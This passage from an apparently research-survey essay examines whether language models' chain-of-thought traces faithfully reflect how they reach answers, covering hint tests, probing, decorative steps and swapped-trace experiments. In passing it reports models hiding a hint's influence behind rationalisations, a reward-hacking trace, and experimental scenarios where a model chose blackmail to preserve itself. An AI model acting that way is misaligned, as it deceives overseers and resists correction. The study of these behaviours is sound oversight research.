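Models can also leave out influences that no researcher planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They asked each question separately, without showing the model its other answer. Unless X and Y are the same size, one answer should be yes and the other no. Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time.

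Suppose a model is asked whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers swapped. It might answer yes both times by giving a different figure for the first river's length. Each trace would look like an ordinary comparison of two lengths, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. Uncertainty about the lengths could also produce contradictory answers, but you'd expect those answers to vary from one attempt to the next. A consistent yes to both questions suggests a bias towards "yes" on that kind of question, and the researchers report preliminary evidence of such biases.

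This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. The same Claude model mentioned the hint in only 25% of the answers that a hint had changed, so the two rates measure different things. Still, a low acknowledgement rate in a hint test doesn't mean that most of a model's ordinary traces are rationalisations.

### Do models omit hints because of style?

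Most written solutions to exam questions justify the answer with facts about the subject. A chemistry solution cites properties of the chemicals, and hardly ever "a professor said so" or "the answer was in the file". A model that has learned to write such solutions may give reasons of this kind regardless of what led it to the answer. The phrase "for readability" may be a similar case.

The professor hint fits this well. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but by Claude Sonnet 4's reading they often then presented the answer as the result of their own analysis. The inserted reasons about Einstein fit too, because models reported the presentable one much more often. In Mehta's data, responses mentioned "according to textbook" 71.8% of the time and a bare "high confidence" tag 36.4% of the time, and a respectable solution might cite a textbook. Chua and Evans also found evidence that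 training with reward models, networks that score responses, makes models less likely to describe cues. That would make sense if those networks give higher scores to answers that look well argued.

But Young's results by type of hint don't fit this explanation well. No exam solution would cite a stolen answer key, yet models credited that hint more often than any other. Young suggests that developers may have trained models to flag ethical violations. If so, mentioning the stolen key could also be expected style for an AI assistant, if not for a student. But an explanation that can account for both high and low rates of crediting hints after the fact predicts very little.

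A rival explanation is that the model had no need to write about the hint. Copying a letter from the prompt takes no intermediate steps, and Anthropic notes that its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace. The company tested whether the model would mention hints more often after training on difficult maths and coding problems, where a trace is more useful. The rate at which it acknowledged hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. Bürger and colleagues also found that models left a patient's sex out of the trace even when they couldn't have reached the diagnosis without one.

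This rival explanation accounts for how a hint can affect the answer without appearing in the text. It doesn't account for why the model then writes a long argument that fish causes cancer, as in Anthropic's example of a reward-hacking trace. But it fits well with the explanation based on style, because if the model doesn't need the words to reach its answer, habits of style can determine them.

Alternatively, the model may have had no usable information about the hint's effect. Zaman and Srivastava took intermediate states from small models processing traces that never mentioned the hint, and converted them into the words those states made probable. Words related to the hint often appeared, especially near "answer" and at transitions such as "however". Lindsey and colleagues likewise traced a user's suggested answer through the network in a calculation where the model worked backwards from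 that answer. So information about the hint can be present while the model writes, but it is less clear whether the model can use it to report that the hint changed its answer. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could see where the stockings were, but still denied that position had affected their choice.

Zaman and Srivastava, who consider many such traces incomplete rather than unfaithful, sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would credit the hint. For the professor hint, one small model reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that the omissions were largely due to compression. But repeated sampling raises any rate that isn't zero. A model that credited the hint in 13% of traces at random would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. They reply that chance alone can't explain the pattern, because the rate barely rose with more samples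 when the hints were in metadata or visual markers. But it would also barely rise if models almost never credited those hints. The difference between the hints may be real, and Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, in which case the traces would again reflect what people customarily mention.

A fairer test of the style explanation would fix its predictions before anyone ran the models. People could read each hint and rate how natural it would be for a student, and for an AI assistant, to cite it in a written justification. If style is the main cause, models should acknowledge highly rated hints more often than low-rated ones, even when the hints are equally effective at changing answers. If the ratings didn't predict which hints models acknowledge, the case for style would rest mainly on examples chosen after the results were known.

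## Reasoning text written after the answer is settled

A model that settles on an answer early can keep weighing options and raising doubts in the usual style, although none of this will change the answer. Researchers call such text performative reasoning. Readers can't recognise it from the text alone, because deliberation written after a decision can look the same as deliberation that leads to one. Researchers therefore try to find out when the model settled on its answer and whether anything it wrote after that affected the answer.

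### Reading the answer before the model gives it

One way to predict a model's answer before it finishes reasoning is to train a probe on its hidden states. Researchers have the model answer thousands of multiple-choice questions and save its hidden states and final answers. They train the probe to predict the final answer from traces cut off at random points. On a new question, the probe gives a probability for each answer choice after every token. If it gives B a 95% probability a tenth of the way through the reasoning, and the model ends up choosing B, the hidden states already contained information that predicted the answer at that stage.

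Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their hidden states. A probe that saw one token's hidden state at a time predicted R1's answer 32% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A probe that could use all the text so far, and learned which tokens to draw on, reached 88%. To test whether this second probe was reading the answer from the hidden states or computing it itself, they trained another probe on random labels, which scored at chance. But any probe trained on random labels would score at chance on new questions, so the result doesn't show whether the second probe was computing the answer.

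They also used forced answering, which needs no probe. They cut a trace short, added text that ends the thinking and begins the answer, and recorded the probability that the model gave each letter. They then showed the same partial traces to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to infer from the text alone which answer the model would give, without solving the question, or reply "N/A". If the probe and the forced answers predict the final letter when Gemini can't, the model hasn't yet written down what its hidden states already indicate.

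### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared results on MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the trace, while Gemini reached similar accuracy only later. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same.

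On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved over the trace. To quantify the contrast, the researchers compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose. A difference near 0 means the answer became readable from the text about as fast as it did by other means.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
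| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, which kept about half of its gap on the hard questions. The probes were also less accurate on GPQA-Diamond (68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS) because the researchers trained them only on MMLU-Redux. A poor probe could make a model look undecided when it has already settled on an answer. Forced answering doesn't have this problem and shows the same pattern, so the probes' weakness can't fully explain the contrast.

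Researchers can also use a probe to decide when to end the trace. If they stop as soon as the probe's confidence is high enough, and accuracy stays about the same, then the model didn't need the remaining text to get those results. In the study's headline figures, stopping early cut up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. At two settings for R1, it cut 68% and 50% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy in both cases.

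The probe supplied the answers in this test, so the missing text might still have changed R1's answer if R1 had written it. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. The experiment with shortened coding traces has a similar limit, because another model wrote the program.

### Backtracking and "aha" moments

Boppana and colleagues report that sudden turning points in a trace, such as "wait" or "aha", occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. They conclude that these passages reflect real uncertainty and aren't just a learned style.

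One of their examples is a question about what Python 3 prints for `print tuple[0]`. The probe at first predicted the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions and corrected itself. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time, so a reader would have been right to treat the written correction as a real change in R1's answer.

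The counts support a weaker claim than "almost exclusively". Gemini marked each turning point, meaning a place where a model backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Those traces had 2.0 turning points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Turning points were therefore about twice as common in traces where the probe was less confident, but they also occurred where its confidence stayed at 90% or above. The less confident group would also include a trace that started at 85% and rose steadily, so this comparison doesn't isolate large shifts.

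The researchers looked for shifts in the probe within ten steps of a turning point. R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. The patterns also changed with the window size.

A reader learns less from the word "wait" than from an actual change of course. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counted sentences that open with words such as "wait", "but" or "check". These were about equally common before and after the point of commitment. Gemini was instructed to mark only genuine changes of direction. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also found that backtracking matters. It had a model rewrite a trace from a given sentence onwards, and replacing sentences about planning or uncertainty affected the final answer more than replacing recalled facts or calculations.

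### Comparing the two at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. After each reasoning step, they checked whether the model had internally committed to the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text so far. To check for commitment, they converted the model's hidden states into word probabilities and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. Alignment is the share of steps at which the two checks agree. If a model commits at step 4 of 10 and writes the answer at step 8, the checks disagree at steps 4 to 7, so alignment is 60%.

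The average was 61.9%, but scores depended far more on the benchmark than on the model, averaging about 78% on GPQA-Diamond and 27% on ProsQA, a planning task. The high figure for GPQA-Diamond fits what Boppana and colleagues found, but a model that never leans towards the right answer and never writes it would also score 100%, which may inflate the figure on a benchmark this hard. Some individual results are odd. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 90% with 7 billion parameters, 19% with 14 billion and 90% with 32 billion. I suspect something besides commitment affected those scores, perhaps the format of the answers.

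Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches as deliberation that continues after the model has committed. Their criterion is that the measured probability hardly changes during a mismatched step. But a probability can also be stable at a low level, such as when the trace has already given the right answer and the measure hasn't detected it. In 85% of these cases, they did not find the model committing at least two steps before the text gives the answer. The 58.0% is also a share of mismatches, not of all the text in a trace, so it doesn't measure how much of a typical trace is performative.

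Their interventions are better evidence. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more damage. Cutting a trace at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting the same trace at random. (If such steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves more of the trace intact, which could explain part of the difference.)

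In the five models tested with and without traces, alignment tended to be lower on benchmarks where the trace helped more. This complicates the idea that traces are most trustworthy where models need them most, but the correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on ProsQA, where traces help models but match their internal commitment poorly.

### Which steps matter

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of single steps. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Berkeley, made small random changes to the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately, and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

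score = ½ × ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

The second condition is needed because steps can compensate for each other. Suppose altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are altered too. The first result alone would make the step look useless, but its score is 0.205. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

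On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, most of its accuracy survived, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly hurt it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of a third.)

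Decorative steps were mixed in with steps that mattered, and later steps scored higher on average. This is hard to reconcile with the simple account that the model settles on an answer early and every later step is decorative. The method works better on calculations than on plans, because a planning sentence may contain no numbers to change.

Other experiments suggest that the influence of a trace depends on the type of task. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tested for causal bypass, in which the answer reaches the output without depending on the trace. They replaced the hidden states over the trace with states from a run that had no trace, and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability, D₁. They then replaced the same number of states elsewhere in the prompt, which gave a drop D₂. The trace's influence is

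(D₁ − D₂) / (D₁ + D₂)

with negative values set to zero, and the bypass score is 1 minus this. Influence was 0 on both factual questions, between 0 and 0.13 on three arithmetic problems, and between 0 and 0.56 on three logic problems. Even where the average was low, two of the arithmetic problems had narrow ranges of layers in which influence reached 1. This was a pilot with eight prompts and a model of half a billion parameters, and the highest score belonged to a wrong answer, so it offers little more than a hint.

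*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) provides much more data. Jia and Mu took reasoning traces that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, put an error in one step, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue.

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
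| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers used different kinds of error for school maths and the other questions. When they planted only numerical errors, the rate still rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. So the model seems to depend more on its text when problems are harder. But errors are also harder to notice in harder problems, and the experiment can't fully separate these effects.

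### Whether the early answer is final

An answer that researchers can extract early may be only a first guess. If so, it would probably change often as the trace continues and depend on how researchers ask for it.

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) repeatedly asked for an answer at different points in maths traces from two models, and noted when several consecutive answers first agreed. In half the traces, this happened within the first tenth of the text. The agreed answers were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for answers at the end. Two differently worded requests at the same point produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth, but only 16% in the final third. A model may therefore give an early answer only because the researchers asked for one.

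*Drop the Act* (2026) acknowledges that forced answering detects when a correct answer becomes extractable, but not what caused it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that even an unforced reading can depend on wording, because researchers must choose which phrases count as each answer.

Confidence seems to be a better guide than repetition to when a model can stop reasoning. Mo and colleagues also tested a method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer. It used 28% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best rule based on agreement lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for the same saving. The savings in *Reasoning Theater* also relied on confidence, so these findings don't contradict them.

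Estimates of when models commit to an answer vary widely. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents choosing moves such as left or right, a median of 50.6% of the trace came after the model had committed to its move. For written addition, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* places commitment near the end, but it uses a strict definition in which an early correct answer doesn't count if the model later gives a wrong one.

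Models also seem able to form an answer before they write a reasoning trace, then abandon it when the trace argues for another. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the trace in five small models that answered two-option questions. On most tasks, the probe ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case more than 90% of the time. It did worst on logical deduction, where the trace also tended to help most. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted a misleading trace on questions about anachronisms, every model changed more than half its answers.

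Cox and colleagues also pushed hidden states in the direction the probe had found. This often reversed the answer, and the trace then contained false claims supporting the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". But they applied the push at every token of the trace, so the result doesn't show that the state before the trace decides the answer by itself.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used probes to predict, before any visible thinking, whether a model would call a tool. Researchers could use the same method to predict which functions will get a docstring. If the predictions were accurate, the model might have made the choice before writing "I'll add a docstring for readability". The test would need requests that only sometimes lead to docstrings, because otherwise the outcome could be predicted without a probe.

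### Whether the later text is a check

Text that a model writes after reaching an early answer could serve as a check on that answer, much as a programmer tests a finished function. The programmer's test is a real check even if it finds no bugs and the function stays the same. If the model's text works this way, it would leave most correct answers unchanged and change mainly the wrong ones.

Mo and colleagues' data fit that prediction. Under one of their stopping rules, 216 stops fixed an answer that the model later changed in the full trace. The change was from wrong to right in 155 cases, from right to wrong in 16, and from one wrong answer to another in 45. In some of the 155 corrected cases, the model may not have finished reasoning when it was stopped, but the later text was useful either way.

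Zhao and colleagues tested passages that look like checks more directly, by altering the numbers in earlier steps and leaving a correct check in place. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check and answered wrongly. When the researchers shifted the model's hidden states during ignored checks in a direction associated with influential steps, the model recovered in up to about 51% of cases. So models do check their work in writing, but a passage that reads like a check may have no effect on the answer, even when there is an error to catch.

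### Whether the edits are realistic

Many of these experiments insert text into a model's trace that the model would never have written itself. If models give such text less weight, editing a step will make the step seem to affect the answer less than it normally does. Replacing the step with text the model might have written should then have a larger effect.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of adding sentences of doubt or ethical concern to a model's reasoning, using fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other reasoning traces, had effects clustered near zero. Sampling the model's own continuations until one expressed the same idea had substantially larger effects, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely.

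They also found that models often restate a deleted idea later, so they kept resampling until it was gone. This let them test a stated reason similar to "for readability". Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and doing so had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Plans had more influence. Clumsy edits can't explain the weak effect of the stated motive, because here the model wrote the replacements itself.

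*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside GPT-OSS-20B when its written reasoning is edited. The model added three-digit numbers in steps, and the researchers changed one intermediate sum. The next step followed the changed number only 21.1% of the time. When they forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited runs, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns from edited runs, it was 14.7%. The model apparently uses these intermediate sums in ordinary addition, but shifts its attention away when one looks wrong. Forcing attention is artificial, so 73.3% isn't necessarily the rate at which the model normally relies on them either.

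This objection applies to Zhao and colleagues' random changes to numbers, so the shares of decorative steps they report may well be too high. Jia and Mu's low rate on school maths could also reflect how easily the model spots a planted mistake. The objection applies much less to probes, because they read hidden states without altering the trace. On easy questions, the probe and forced answering gave similar results for R1, so this is the best-supported case of reasoning text written after the answer was settled.

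## Whether the meaning of the text matters to the model

A trace can improve a model's answer without its words meaning anything to the model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest thinking of the trace as extra text that the model learns to add to its own prompt. If T is the task and PA is the added text, training only has to find text for which

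P(correct answer | T + PA) > P(correct answer | T)

This inequality does not require PA to make sense. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Arizona State University, points out that gibberish added to a prompt can get a model past its safety training, so text that no person can interpret may still strongly affect a model.

Kambhampati and colleagues call this view speculative. They think traces look like human reasoning because models imitate "cultural routines" in their training text. They claim only that readers can't rely on traces to make sense, not that traces never do. Researchers can test the idea by giving a model text that has the form of reasoning but wrong or no content, and seeing how much of the benefit remains.

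### Dots instead of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the reasoning with a row of dots. In their main task, a model had to decide whether any three items in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. A model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with the dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

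The dots help because the network computes hidden states at every token, whatever the token is. At each dot, it can add a different pair of items, and the next layer can look for a third item that completes the sum. But the model can only use dots for work that splits into independent parts, because a dot, unlike a written number, can't carry a finished result back to the bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues had to train the model on worked examples that split the problem this way. Ordinary step-by-step examples didn't teach it to use the dots, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without them.

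Some larger models now benefit without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On chains of simple equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on other tasks, such as adding the atomic numbers of two elements (21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3).

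The researchers could also read intermediate values, such as the two atomic numbers, from the hidden states at the dots. When they replaced those states with ones from a similar equation problem, the model's answer changed 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases it became the other problem's answer. So the model was doing computation relevant to its answer at those positions, although the text there was meaningless.

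### Mazes with the wrong traces

A trace copied from another problem is a harder test because it looks like reasoning but has the wrong content. Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A\*, a standard search algorithm, solves such mazes by exploring the most promising squares first, and its log of the squares it considers can serve as a trace. A program can then check every step of a model's trace.

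They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, always with the correct path as the answer. Some models saw only the path, some also saw the correct log, and some saw the path with a log from a different maze. The table gives the share of test mazes each model solved.

| Trained on | Tested on | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
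| Mazes without loops | Mazes without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Randomly placed walls | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Cave-like mazes | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did better than the models trained on correct traces. Mixing the two kinds of trace lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as swapped traces came to make up a large majority of the mix. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness.

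Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes solved a maze after an invalid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions made this more common for the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share rose slightly for the model trained on mazes without loops.

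The paper's appendix has a less dramatic result. There the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes without loops:

| Tested on | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of maze | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Mazes with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Cave-like mazes | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

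Valmeekam and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their main finding, because the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the original Qwen model. But training without traces helped at least as much in these tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to the swapped traces. Correct traces, however, clearly helped with long corridors.

The appendix also shows that a model can solve most of these mazes without writing a trace. The small model's 10% therefore reflects how poorly it learned from paths alone. Swapped traces may have helped it by providing extra forward passes, or by giving it far more text about squares and their neighbours to learn from. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

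### Grade-school mathematics with the wrong traces

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar experiment on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. How many organs does the marsh have? Numbers wrap around after 22, so 21 + 18 is 16. The correct trace goes through five operations:

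- ilea per manatee: 18
- manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: 21
- organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 16
- organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 14

The program that generates a problem also records which quantities depend on which, so a checker can verify that each step in a trace uses the right quantities.

The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. "Clean" traces are correct, and "swapped" traces come from other problems. For "shuffled" traces, they jumbled the tokens in the opening sentences and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of correct answers.

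| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the lowest scores are little evidence that a model can solve the problems. Two runs with clean traces differed by ten points on the longest problems, so the 10% shuffled model's small lead is probably noise.

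The swapped model's 81.7% is lower than the 87.6% for no trace at all. Most of the test problems in that column were short, and the swapped model solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote a trace about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the right answer, 11. It wrote almost the same trace when asked how many animals a place called Newt Nook has. Puduppully and colleagues call such traces "pure ritual", which seems fair.

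In the mazes, the small models usually did at least as well with swapped traces as with correct ones. On the word problems, they did far worse with swapped traces as the problems grew longer. The researchers suggest the results differ because the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on the same grid, whereas longer word problems require more steps in sequence. That fits the theory about dots, which can't pass the result of one step on to the next.

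The shuffled traces show that text can help a model even when no reader could follow it. With the first 30% of each trace shuffled, no trace passed the checker, but the model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as without a trace. However, the shuffling kept the names and numbers and left the later sentences intact. The model could do without the word order of the opening sentences, but losing it did more harm on longer problems.

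### Right answers after invalid traces

The clean model was trained only on correct traces, yet it sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still got the answer right. Its correct answers followed invalid traces 0.5% of the time at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23.

In 366 of those 750 traces, the checker could find the fault without looking at the problem, for example because the trace used a symbol that it had never defined. In the other 384, it could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem. In one of these, the problem set the number of a stork's thalami at 7 more than the number of an owl's organs, but the model added 7 to the number of the owl's cells. The owl had 0 of each, so the mistake did not change the result. In 234 of the 384 traces, the faulty step still gave the right value, as it did here. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero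 cancelled the error.

Most of these 384 traces are derivations with an error that happened not to make the answer wrong, and have little in common with the trace about canned peas. The rise to 31.6% also comes partly from falling accuracy. As problems get longer, the model makes more errors, so answers that are right despite an error make up a larger share of the correct ones. A valid trace still strongly predicted a correct answer. By the paper's counts, at 23 operations the answer was right after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones. Checking every step against the problem would therefore have told a reader a lot about whether the answer was right, but a reader who only considered whether the trace was convincing could have missed half of the faults.

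Puduppully and colleagues also examined apparent planning in the traces. The researchers who created iGSM had observed that models calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence that the models work out in advance which quantities they will need. But the training traces never contained an unnecessary calculation. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on problems with 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model.

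They then gave the clean model existing problems with a different question at the end. Among the 20-operation problems it answered correctly, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. When the problems contained more irrelevant information, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question. This suggests that habit accounts for some of the apparent planning, but the model still left out everything unnecessary in over 90% of these traces.

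### Text as stored state

The shuffled traces raise the possibility that a model uses its words differently from how a reader does. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea with a thought experiment. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds you lose your memory. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write whatever helped you continue, perhaps in a private code, and it wouldn't have to describe what you had just done.

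In a shorter version for the web, Levy and colleagues imagine using the board to find the ninth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. You could write 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 34, which would record your results but none of the mental arithmetic. Or you could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 whenever you read one. The board would then show 11, 11, 12, 13, 15 and so on up to 44. Anyone watching would think you were making mistakes, but you would still get 34.

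On this view, a trace is the stored state of a calculation. A phrase like "I need to reconsider this approach" might mark a point to return to, or do something with no equivalent in English. Similarly, the phrase "for readability" could steer a model towards tidier code even if readability was not its reason for adding a docstring.

The thought experiment shows that a private code is possible, but not that models use one. Levy and colleagues acknowledge a reason to doubt that they do. Models learn from so much ordinary language that using words in their usual sense may be easier than encoding and decoding them, which would take extra computation.

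The limited evidence favours the view that the text has its ordinary meaning for the model, at least for numbers. Brauer and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 solve the equations in writing. Each intermediate value became readable in the hidden states just before the model wrote it, so the model was writing the numbers it had computed. The problems were short and in a fixed format, and the result might not hold for a long trace in free prose.

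The prose in a reasoning trace may matter less than the numbers and the explicit answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that traces stripped of all natural language, with their lines in arbitrary order, still led to 83% accuracy. A model did need both of those parts, so some of that 83% may come from simply finding the answer in the trace.

### From puzzles to research mathematics

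The maze and iGSM models are tiny by current standards, and people disagree about what such experiments show about commercial models. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do perform better than ordinary language models, that their traces aren't necessarily faithful, and that much of the text isn't useful and can be removed. All three claims fit the evidence so far, and none implies that the content of a trace never matters.

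Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both the maze and the iGSM studies, goes further and calls the traces "mumblings". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace fills the model's context with text that makes a suitable solution easier to retrieve, much as a person might mutter to jog their memory. The exact words would hardly matter, although related ones might help. This is hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's own later results on iGSM, where clean traces led to 83% accuracy at 20 operations and swapped traces did no better than no traces. The hypothesis could explain these results only if "related" meant something close to "correct".

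*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on certain puzzles. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called the results "wrong" and attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. His reply is about accuracy and doesn't address the Arizona State work. A newer model could solve all of Apple's puzzles and still write traces that misrepresent how it solved them.

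Goedecke raises a more relevant objection in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about another Arizona State paper. The model in that paper had only about 600,000 parameters. Goedecke argues that such a model is too small to reason and that its rigid notation leaves no room to write "wait" and try something else. The maze and iGSM models are hundreds of times larger, and the A\* logs do include dead ends. But these models were also trained from scratch on a fixed notation, and never on ordinary language.

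The finding that swapped traces work as well as correct ones doesn't seem to generalize. It didn't hold for Qwen3-8B on long corridors or for the small models on longer word problems. Work on fine-tuning gives the sceptics some support. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on traces with wrong content did little harm, while the structure of the traces was critical. However, a wrong trace can still be relevant to the problem. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters improved after training on traces with wrong final answers, and suggests that they learned partly from the many valid steps in those traces.

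The finding that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee valid traces probably does carry over to larger models, since such a reward doesn't depend on the steps at any model size. DeepSeek V3's gains from dots suggest that larger models may also depend less on the words in their traces for some problems.

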